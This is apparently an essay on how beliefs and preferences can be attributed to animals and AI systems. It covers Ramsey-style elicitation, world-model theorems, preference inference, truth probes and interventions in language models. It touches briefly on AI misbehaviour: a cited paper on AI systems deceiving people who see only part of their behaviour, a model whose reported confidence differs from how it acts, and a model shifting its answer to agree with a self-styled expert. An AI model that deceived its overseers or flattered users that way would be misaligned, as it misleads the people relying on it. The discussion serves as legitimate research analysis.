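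Findling and colleagues acknowledge that someone might call the signal attention or preparation for movement. They answer that the name matters less than the signal's properties. The signal predicts the animal's choices, especially when the pattern is invisible, and depends on several past choices. A functionalist would identify a belief in the same way. But every correct answer earned the same drink, so the side more likely to be right was also the side with more expected reward, as in Yang and Shadlen's task.

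*The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate* reports a brain-imaging study of people that tried to remove this ambiguity. Participants reported a probability on a slider, and the researchers controlled statistically for the reward participants could expect and the movements they were about to make. Activity in an area towards the back of the left side of the brain still rose with the reported probability. Statistical controls are weaker than changing the rewards directly, but the result suggests that some brain activity tracks probability separately from value.

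### From one trained question to any proposition

Even a perfect signal for the side of a screen would be a small part of Nora's credence function. She has opinions about trains, buses, her sister and the weather, and she can combine them in propositions she has never considered. Each experiment tracks a single question that the experimenters chose, usually after the animal has had long training, and gives the animal one main desire, for a drink. Elliott's test for the monks would require more, since the same state of belief would have to guide different choices when the animal's desires changed.

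The results also do little to support type identity. Findling and colleagues fitted their decoder separately to each recording because no two mice have the same neurons, so the same expectation can correspond to different patterns of activity in different animals. The results are consistent with Davidson's denial of strict psychophysical laws, since a signal that accounts for 28% of the variation in an estimate is far from a strict law.

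The method would be hard to extend to most beliefs. It needs hundreds of trials in which an expectation rises and falls, so that researchers can see which brain activity changes with it. The woman with the umbrella has believed for forty years that umbrellas keep off rain, and her confidence in this has probably never changed.

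## Reading an AI system's beliefs from its choices

A programmer can write a credence into a machine, whereas neuroscientists have to search a brain for something that plays that role. For example, a program that decides whether a delivery robot should carry a rain cover may store 0.2 as the probability of rain and revise it by the laws of probability when a forecast arrives. This program is a Bayesian agent in the plainest sense. People also use the term for a trained system, such as a neural network, that acts as if it stored and revised probabilities although nobody wrote any into it. In a third use, the term refers to an observer's model of a system, which may predict what the system does without matching anything inside it.

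Ramsey's method applies in all these cases. An observer could offer gambles to the rain-cover program, calculate a probability of 0.2 from its choices, and then look inside the program for that number. A neural network's choices might also give 0.2, but the network may not store a number to compare it with. Someone who predicts a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as 90% confident that the room is cold has no reason to expect a 0.9 anywhere inside it.

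Even a stored number may not be the system's credence. Suppose a fault in the rain-cover program doubles the number before every decision. Its memory contains 0.2 under the heading "probability of rain", but it chooses as if the probability were 0.4. On Ramsey's definition, the program believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain. A functionalist could agree, since the doubled number guides the choices. The programmer's label helps us find the stored number, but we still need the choices to find out how it affects what the program does.

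### Finding a probability from a change of plan

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can work out how a trained agent's surroundings behave from what the agent does when given different goals, as long as the agent is good enough at achieving them.

Suppose that each time a robot presses a button, a lift comes with probability 0.3. An observer asks the robot to press the button ten times, and lets it succeed in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then get the lift at most *r* times, or turn right first and then get it more than *r* times. The better choice depends on *r*:

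| *r* | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A robot that always makes the better choice turns right when *r* is 2 and left when *r* is 3. An observer who knows nothing about the lift can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, because the better choice changes at 3 only in that range. With a hundred presses instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

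Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. For every goal in a large set, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, the robot may turn either way when *r* is 2 or 3, since the worse choice is still more than half as good as the better one. The observer then learns less from the point where the robot switches.

The theorem also depends on the depth of the goals, *n*, which is the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to achieve in order. If P is the true probability of some result of an action and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

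|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the lift, with δ at 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. When *n* is 1,001, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives an estimate within about 0.06 of the true value. Agents that can carry out long plans therefore reveal a lot about their surroundings, even if they often fail.

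The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random. Richens and colleagues prove that the method fails for agents that pursue only the immediate results of their actions, because such an agent's choices can be perfect without revealing any of the probabilities.

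*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below 1/2. Otherwise the theorem would cover a robot that tossed a coin to decide which way to turn. That robot would succeed half the time whatever *r* was, so it would do at least half as well as the best robot, but we could learn nothing about the lift from its choices.

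Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that the procedure can work on less competent agents than the theorem assumes, at least in a very small world.

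### How the theorem differs from Ramsey's method

The observer uses the robot's change of direction as Ramsey used Nora's point of indifference between gambles. But Ramsey had to discover what Nora wanted, whereas the observer chooses the robot's goals. The robot is more like Ramsey's traveller, whose wants we took as given.

The two methods also measure different things. Ramsey's method gives Nora's credence that her train will be late, which may be badly wrong. The theorem gives the true probability, because it assumes that the agent is competent. Suppose an engineer repairs the lift so that it comes 60% of the time, but the robot has not noticed and still turns left when *r* is 3. The robot no longer meets the theorem's conditions, and the estimate of about 0.3 is wrong about the lift, though we would very naturally call 0.3 the robot's credence.

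Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that covers this case. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model of the world, and the same procedure then recovers that model. This version is closer to what Ramsey wanted, and it requires much less consistency from the agent than Savage's axioms do. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that one exists.

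The original theorem does not assume a model, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It proves that the probabilities can be calculated from the agent's complete set of choices. A lookup table like the one that copied Nora's choices, with an entry for every goal and every history, would also meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan, or shown what it knows in any deeper sense. The theorem is good evidence that capable agents carry information about the world, but it leaves open whether they carry it in states that a functionalist would call beliefs.

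### Telling a preference from a mistake

A robot that turned the wrong way might have a false belief about where the lift is, plan badly, or want something other than the goal it was given. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its planning errors.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what someone wants from what she does. It usually represents what she wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent plans perfectly, an observer who can choose the agent's surroundings needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.

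Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption of perfect planning. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including any biases. Suppose we know everything Nora would do in every situation. At least these explanations fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
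- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.

More observations cannot help, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. If a machine tried to help Nora without assuming anything about how she plans, then whatever it did, there would be some reward function on which it fell short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper.

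The three explanations above are contrived, but they are about as simple as any that fit Nora's behaviour, so scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits the data does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate Nora's behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else.

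Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. We can explain Nora's choices by saying that she loves the sea and usually manages to get what she loves, or that she hates the sea and usually manages to get what she hates. The second explanation adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the difference in length but do not prove it. They admit that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language that made the sensible account very short. But designing that language would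 require already knowing which account was right.

This problem is worse than the choice between the sober and hopeful descriptions of Ivo. Both descriptions assume that he maximizes expected utility, and they agree about which outcomes he prefers. Without that assumption, we cannot even tell whether he likes letters.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about when someone has made a mistake. These assumptions are very close to Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson thought nobody could interpret a speaker without that principle, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports him in the case of preferences.

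Researchers have since tried to find out how little they need to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit an agent with systematic errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who judge an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. If we know how their beliefs depend on what they see, we can sometimes work out what they want. In other examples, several reward functions still fit, and pursuing the wrong one can lead to a bad result. So a model of someone's beliefs can help reveal their desires, as the umbrella problem suggests, but it does not always determine them.

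### Asking language models to choose

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models directly which states of the world they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt contained two descriptions, labelled A and B, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question with the descriptions in both orders.

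They then assumed that the utility of each outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The model's probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ turns numbers into probabilities, as it did for the monkeys that chose between juices. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time.

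The larger models' choices were highly consistent. The largest models produced a circle in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, whereas random answers would produce one in a quarter of sets. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics, such as countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

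The question resembles Davidson's basic evidence, except that the researchers assume they know what the sentences mean to the model. Because the choices are between outcomes rather than gambles, they measure something like desire but not credences.

Critics have objected to the form of the question because many models favour an option based on where it appears. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers disagree about whether models respond to an option's position or to the letter labelling it.

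Swapping the descriptions controls for both possibilities, because each outcome then appears equally often as A in first place and as B in second place. But a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so after averaging it looks as if it had compared the outcomes and found them equally good.

The preferences a model shows also depend on whether it has to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to compare the value of lives in different countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. When the models had to favour one country, a ranking appeared. When they could also give a neutral answer, the countries' scores were much more even. The ranking may therefore reflect slight tendencies that matter only when the model has no other way to answer. But the neutral answer is not clearly more revealing, since developers may have trained the models to be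 diplomatic.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which varies an outcome in seven steps and checks whether the model's choices change to match. Other researchers have compared a model's answers to different kinds of question. If a model judges that someone would pay £8 for a mug and £3 for a pen, it should also judge that she would pay £5 to exchange the pen for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize such answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so this does not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but the inconsistency resembles the preference reversals that psychologists found in people.

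### Whether preferred outcomes affect a model's work

If these utilities are like desires, they should affect what a model does as well as what it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They compared entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly with entries written for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged each pair without knowing which entry was written for which outcome.

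The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one, so the models could have done better work. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse.

This is good evidence that a consistent ranking of outcomes need not motivate a model in other tasks. But the umbrella problem applies here too, since a model might want the outcome but have no reason to try harder because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that models do not simply ignore the promise, though they may have learned to resist harmful requests whether or not they believe the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences did predict what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused.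 The measured utilities may therefore work like desires in some ways but not others.

### What it means to say that a model is confident

Researchers often describe a language model as, for example, 75% confident in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers mean such descriptions literally, whether the descriptions could be true, and whether anyone can measure a model's confidence.

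Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to a model. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and they worry that a model could give well-calibrated answers by imitating a well-calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence could differ from the number it reports. Researchers also rely on reports and repeated answers rather than on patterns of choice. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers use credences to describe mental states that help explain what a model does, not to summarise its choices.

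Whether models have such states is a separate question. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that they do. Credences might explain how a model can find its way around a place described only in text, but so might statistical patterns in language that help it predict the next word.

They are more doubtful about the measurements. One can ask a model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probability it gives to a word such as "True". A single report depends partly on chance, because the program that runs the model picks each word by a weighted lottery. Repeating the question reduces this problem, but the results then depend on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. If the network gives the possible next words scores of *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the probability of word *k* at temperature *T* is

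exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / [exp(*x*₁ / *T*) + exp(*x*₂ / *T*) + …]

Suppose a model can answer only "Yes", with a score of 1.1, or "No", with a score of 0. It answers "Yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 75% at 1 and 63% at 2. Its credence presumably does not change with the temperature.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from the model's training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible next words. But they say we still lack a reason to think that the resulting frequencies match the model's credences. Also, the probability of the word "True" is the probability that this word comes next, and it is unclear how to turn that into a credence about the world.

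Their objections count against these measurements, but a follower of Ramsey would have started by looking for the model's credences in its choices.

### When models act instead of only answering

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that a language model's choices can reveal its beliefs. They mention Ramsey and Davidson as precedents for inferring beliefs from behaviour, but argue that language models provide too little of it, because a model only outputs probabilities for the next word, does not plan far ahead, and may have no preferences.

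An AI model also has no use for winnings. The usual way to reward honest forecasts is to pay $1 − (1 − *x*)² for a stated credence of *x* in a claim that turns out to be true, and $1 − *x*² if the claim turns out to be false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects about 79 cents if she says 0.7 and 75 cents if she says 0.9. But this gives a model no reason to be honest if it can't receive the money or doesn't care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for beliefs in the network's internal activity, for instance with probes.

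This view was reasonable for a model that only answers questions. But developers now also run language models as agents, which use software tools and take many steps towards a goal set by a user. Such an agent does plan, and its actions have downsides and consequences within the task. Someone measuring its credences does not need to pay it, as long as it pursues the goal.

Suppose an agent has repaired a program and can either submit it or first run a test that would find any remaining fault and let the agent fix it. A working program scores 10 points, a faulty one scores 0, and running the test deducts points. The agent is in the same position as Ramsey's traveller. If the most it will give up for the test is 2 points, the same formula gives it a credence of 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, that its repair already works.

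An experimenter also has an advantage over Davidson, whose students changed as he questioned them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that one can reset a language model so that every conversation starts from the same state. An experimenter can therefore offer the test at many prices without the agent remembering earlier offers. But each offer may still affect the agent's opinion, as the stranger's offer affected Nora's, because mentioning a test may suggest that something is wrong.

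Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains. An agent that skips a test when testing would lose it few points may be confident, but it may also be careless or indifferent to the score. To calculate a credence, we have to assume that the agent wants the points and plans sensibly to get them. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to check that assumption for each model and task.

The experimenter could also ask the agent, in a separate conversation, how likely the repair is to work. Suppose it answers 95%, although it pays for tests as if the probability were 80%. On Ramsey's definition, its credence is 80%. Keeling and Street's researchers, who want to know about a mental state that helps to explain behaviour, would have to find out what in the network produced its answer and its choices.

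## Looking for an AI system's beliefs inside the network

The agent that gives its repair a 95% chance of working, but pays for tests as if the chance were 80%, runs on an artificial neural network. Researchers can record everything that happens in such a network, change any part of it, and run it again from the same starting point, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Researchers can therefore test whether some state inside the network plays the role of the agent's belief.

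A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers. A language model has a list for each word, or part of a word, at every layer. It predicts the next word from the last word's list in the final layer.

### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in four fairly small language models. One set of 1,594 statements was about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and half of them were true. For each layer, they followed these steps:

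1. Run the model on every statement and record the activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement. In their main model this gives 4,096 numbers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the training statements.
3. Multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get a score, *s*. Convert the score to a probability that the statement is true, 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).
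4. Adjust the weights in small steps until the probabilities fit the correct labels for 1,116 of the statements as well as possible.
5. Test the probe on the other 478.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the training produced weights of 2 and 1. A statement with activations of 1.5 and −0.5 would score 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. A statement with activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

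The 0.92 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, not the model's credence. The probe learned to make such estimates from labels the researchers supplied, so if the model had a false belief about a city, training would penalize the probe for reporting that belief correctly.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about truth, which the model may not use. We can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but the noise does not move the car. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output.

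### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to mostly match the facts on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the principle of charity, because an interpreter also starts with what is in plain view. But many other properties coincide with truth on the statements researchers can use for testing. A probe might instead detect whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is easy to check online.

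Coherence requires the state to treat related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. This consistency should extend to sentences built with "and" and "not", and if the state comes in degrees, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. Probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described in 2023 failed this requirement. On one set of common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences contained negations.

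Uniformity means that one method of reading the state should work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Use means that the model should rely on the state to determine its output, as a person relies on a belief.

The requirement of use is Ramsey's condition. A state that met the other three requirements but had no effect on what the model did would be no better a measure of belief than the feelings of conviction Ramsey rejected.

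Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an example Ramsey would have recognized. Someone tells a model that it is raining and that they want to stay dry, and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that state as a belief.

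The coherence requirement comes from Davidson, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite for the view that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs mostly fit together.

Neither Ramsey nor Davidson required uniformity. Ivo's interpreter does not care whether Ivo's brain stores beliefs about the weather and about his post in the same form. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the requirement on practical grounds, because without uniformity researchers could not read a model's opinions on new subjects. They accept that a model without it might still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single internal state of belief.

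### Comparing trained agents with an ideal reasoner

Nobody can calculate exactly what a language model ought to believe. Researchers can do so for smaller networks by choosing the process that generates the data and then calculating what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe at each step.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did this for fourteen tasks. In ten of them a network with a memory predicted the next observation, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two levers that paid different rewards. In one prediction task, a computer picks a coin's bias at random, with every bias equally likely. The network sees twenty tosses, and gives a probability of heads before each one. An ideal reasoner has to remember only the number of heads, *h*, and the number of tails, *t*. Its probability for heads on the next toss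 is

(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *t* + 2)

so after heads, tails and heads, it is 3/5.

Nobody programmed this formula into the networks. The training only rewarded good predictions or, with the levers, high winnings. But the trained networks made predictions almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones and won almost as much from the levers as an ideal player would.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the network and the ideal reasoner. They gave both the same observations and summarized the network's state with as many numbers as the ideal reasoner's state requires, between two and four. These numbers captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states. The researchers then trained another small network to translate one system's states into the other's. If the translation is right, the second system should produce the same output from the translated state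 as the first produces from the original.

This worked well when the researchers translated the trained network's states into the ideal reasoner's. When they instead implanted the ideal reasoner's states in the network, its outputs were sometimes wrong. They suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. The ideal reasoner is in the same state after heads, tails and heads as after tails, heads and heads, but the network may not be, in which case there would be no single correct state to implant. The method may also have contributed, because they set everything else in the network's state to its average value, which could produce combinations that never normally occur.

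The states often matched about as well before training as after it, even though the untrained networks did not behave like ideal reasoners. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large network with random weights ends up in a different state after each sequence of tosses. Its state would then be a complete record of the tosses, and the translator could do the counting. Only the comparison of outputs showed that the trained network had done the counting itself.

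### A posterior inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for probabilities in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next letter or digit in sequences generated by processes with hidden states.

One process has three hidden states. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints a letter. In state 1 it prints A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. States 2 and 3 work the same way, except that the 85% letter is B in state 2 and C in state 3.

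Suppose the process prints A and then B. An observer who knows how the process works, but sees only the letters, should revise her probabilities for the current state like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| After B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

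For the third row, she allows for the chance that the process has changed state. The probability of state 1, for example, is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05. For the last row, she multiplies each probability by how often that state prints B, which gives about 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and divides each result by their total. The last row is her posterior, the probabilities she should have after seeing the evidence.

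If the transformer contains this posterior, it should be in the activations at the letter B. In the last layer these are 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues looked for a single formula that would turn the activations, *a*, into the three probabilities, *b*, for every sequence:

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

Here *W* is a table of 3 × 64 weights and *c* is a list of three constants. For the sequence AB, the formula should give about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The mean squared error over all the sequences was about 0.0004, so the formula was typically off by about 0.02. It still worked well on new sequences when the researchers fitted it to only a fifth of the data. It failed when they shuffled the data so that each sequence had the wrong probabilities.

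But the transformer had to predict the next letter anyway, and for this process the posterior can be calculated from that prediction. For example, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of state 1. So the formula might have recovered only the transformer's predictions.

A second process provides a better test. It prints two random digits, each 0 or 1, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. An observer who knows that the first random digit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both think 0 and 1 equally likely. But they have different beliefs about the process and will make different predictions later.

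The transformer's activations preserved such differences. Shai and colleagues recovered belief states from the activations, and the distances between these states closely matched the distances between the ideal ones (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The recovered distances matched those between predictions of the next digit much less well (*R*² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, and the formula worked only when it combined the activations from every layer. Anyone identifying the transformer's belief with one of its states would therefore have to choose a state that extends through the whole network.

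Shai and colleagues met the requirement of accuracy very well. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer uses these states to carry out Bayesian updating, so their work does not show whether the requirement of use is met. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states, and nobody could calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary language in this way.

### Truth probes that fail on new questions

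Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's success in language models depends heavily on the layer it reads and the kind of statement it is tested on. They scored a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, it scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it systematically ranked false ones above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes had apparently learned a mixture of truth and whether the sentence contained "not".

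Choosing a better layer did not fix the probes' failures on harder questions. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, also changed the truth directions.

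These models were small by current standards, and the probes could detect only information that a weighted sum reveals. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reported that probes generally fail on new kinds of task but transfer between tasks that require only recalling facts.

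Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general truth direction did exist, although most of the probes trained on narrower data did not recover it.

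### Interventions that change what a model does

Ying and colleagues then tested whether a model uses these directions. They shifted a smaller model's activity along a truth direction as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

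The direction that best met the uniformity requirement therefore did worse on the use requirement. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use as a unit. The questions were also all factual, while the general direction partly reflected the model's tendency to agree with users. The effects were small and changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

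Older interventions had clearer effects on behaviour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network produced moves that fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network used the state they had detected with the probes.

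In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the experiment changed a belief rather than a single answer. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections, so the alteration does not amount to a change of belief by Davidson's standard of coherence.

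### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

The small networks revised their probabilities almost ideally, but their training had covered a single kind of problem. Researchers usually test language models by asking for probabilities, calculating from them what the model should conclude after new evidence, and comparing this with what it does conclude. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.2, and says that the barometer would fall with probability 0.9 if rain were coming and 0.3 if it were not. After learning that the barometer has fallen, it should give rain a probability of

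(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

If it answers 0.7, then it has broken Bayes' rule by its own standards, whatever the weather does.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had not yet been trained as assistants, and found that larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concluded that language models generally violate the theorem when they receive evidence during a conversation. With suitable tools, the models could already make complex updates. A model that gets its posterior from a separate program has not calculated it in its own network, although it may still act on the result.

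These results are about what models output. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates it gives, and deliberately makes no claims about the model's internal representations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for a set of possible answers, and calls them the model's internal belief state. These probabilities come from inside the system, but they are the last step before an answer, and they don't show whether the same state would also guide the model's choices, as Ramsey's definition requires.

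### Chalmers's version of radical interpretation

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing a proposition or wanting it to be true. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to.

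His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's important attitudes as they occur. For example, the log of a system playing chess might record that the system aims to win and has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. A log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end.

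Chalmers presents this as a new form of radical interpretation. In his account of the earlier forms, Davidson's interpreter starts from a person's behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts about the person. An interpreter of an AI system would start from its computational facts, including its structure, weights, activations and history, and often from facts about its surroundings. Lewis knew nobody could collect all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can collect nearly all the computational facts about a network.

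Researchers still need a theory that gets them from facts about the network's internals to beliefs. Chalmers identifies two principles that existing theories rely on. The information principle, which probes rely on, is that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. The use principle, which interventions rely on, is that a state represents what it leads the system to deal with.

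Chalmers says that theories based on use alone often leave many interpretations open, as Ivo's preferences did. Considering what information a state carries could help narrow them down, since a state that rises when Ivo sees a reminder from the electricity company is more likely to be his credence in a bill than his dislike of one. But Chalmers says that nobody has a complete theory. He adds that researchers must already know the truth about a subject to use probes, and that it is unclear how to extend probes to goals and probabilities. Shai and colleagues could read probabilities from their transformer because they had already calculated the right ones.

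Some philosophers deny that AI systems have minds, and therefore that they have beliefs. Chalmers suggests setting this dispute aside by using broader notions that do not require a mind. In this broader sense, even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. This is sensible for engineers, but it makes the log easier to fill without showing that its entries are beliefs in the sense that interested Ramsey and Davidson.

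### Whether the altered state is the belief

Suppose researchers find a state in the repair agent that rises with the evidence that its repair works. Before they intervene, the agent will give up at most 2 of the 10 points at stake for a test. When they raise the state, the agent will give up at most half a point, as if its credence had risen from 0.8 to 0.95.

A behaviourist can accept all this. On her view, the agent's belief is its disposition to pay for tests, and the researchers changed that disposition by changing one of its causes. They could also have changed it by rewriting the prompt, and nobody would call the prompt a belief.

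Showing that a state inside the network affects behaviour does little, by itself, to prove that the state is a belief. Chalmers notes that when researchers trace the causes of an answer, the most important activity is usually in the last layer, just before the output. That activity affects the answer but isn't a belief about what the answer is about.

The umbrella problem also arises when researchers intervene on the network. If the agent's credence had stayed at 0.8, but the researchers had made it care only a quarter as much about a working program, the most it would give up would be 0.2 × 2.5, which is again half a point. The researchers cannot tell from this result alone whether they changed a belief or a desire.

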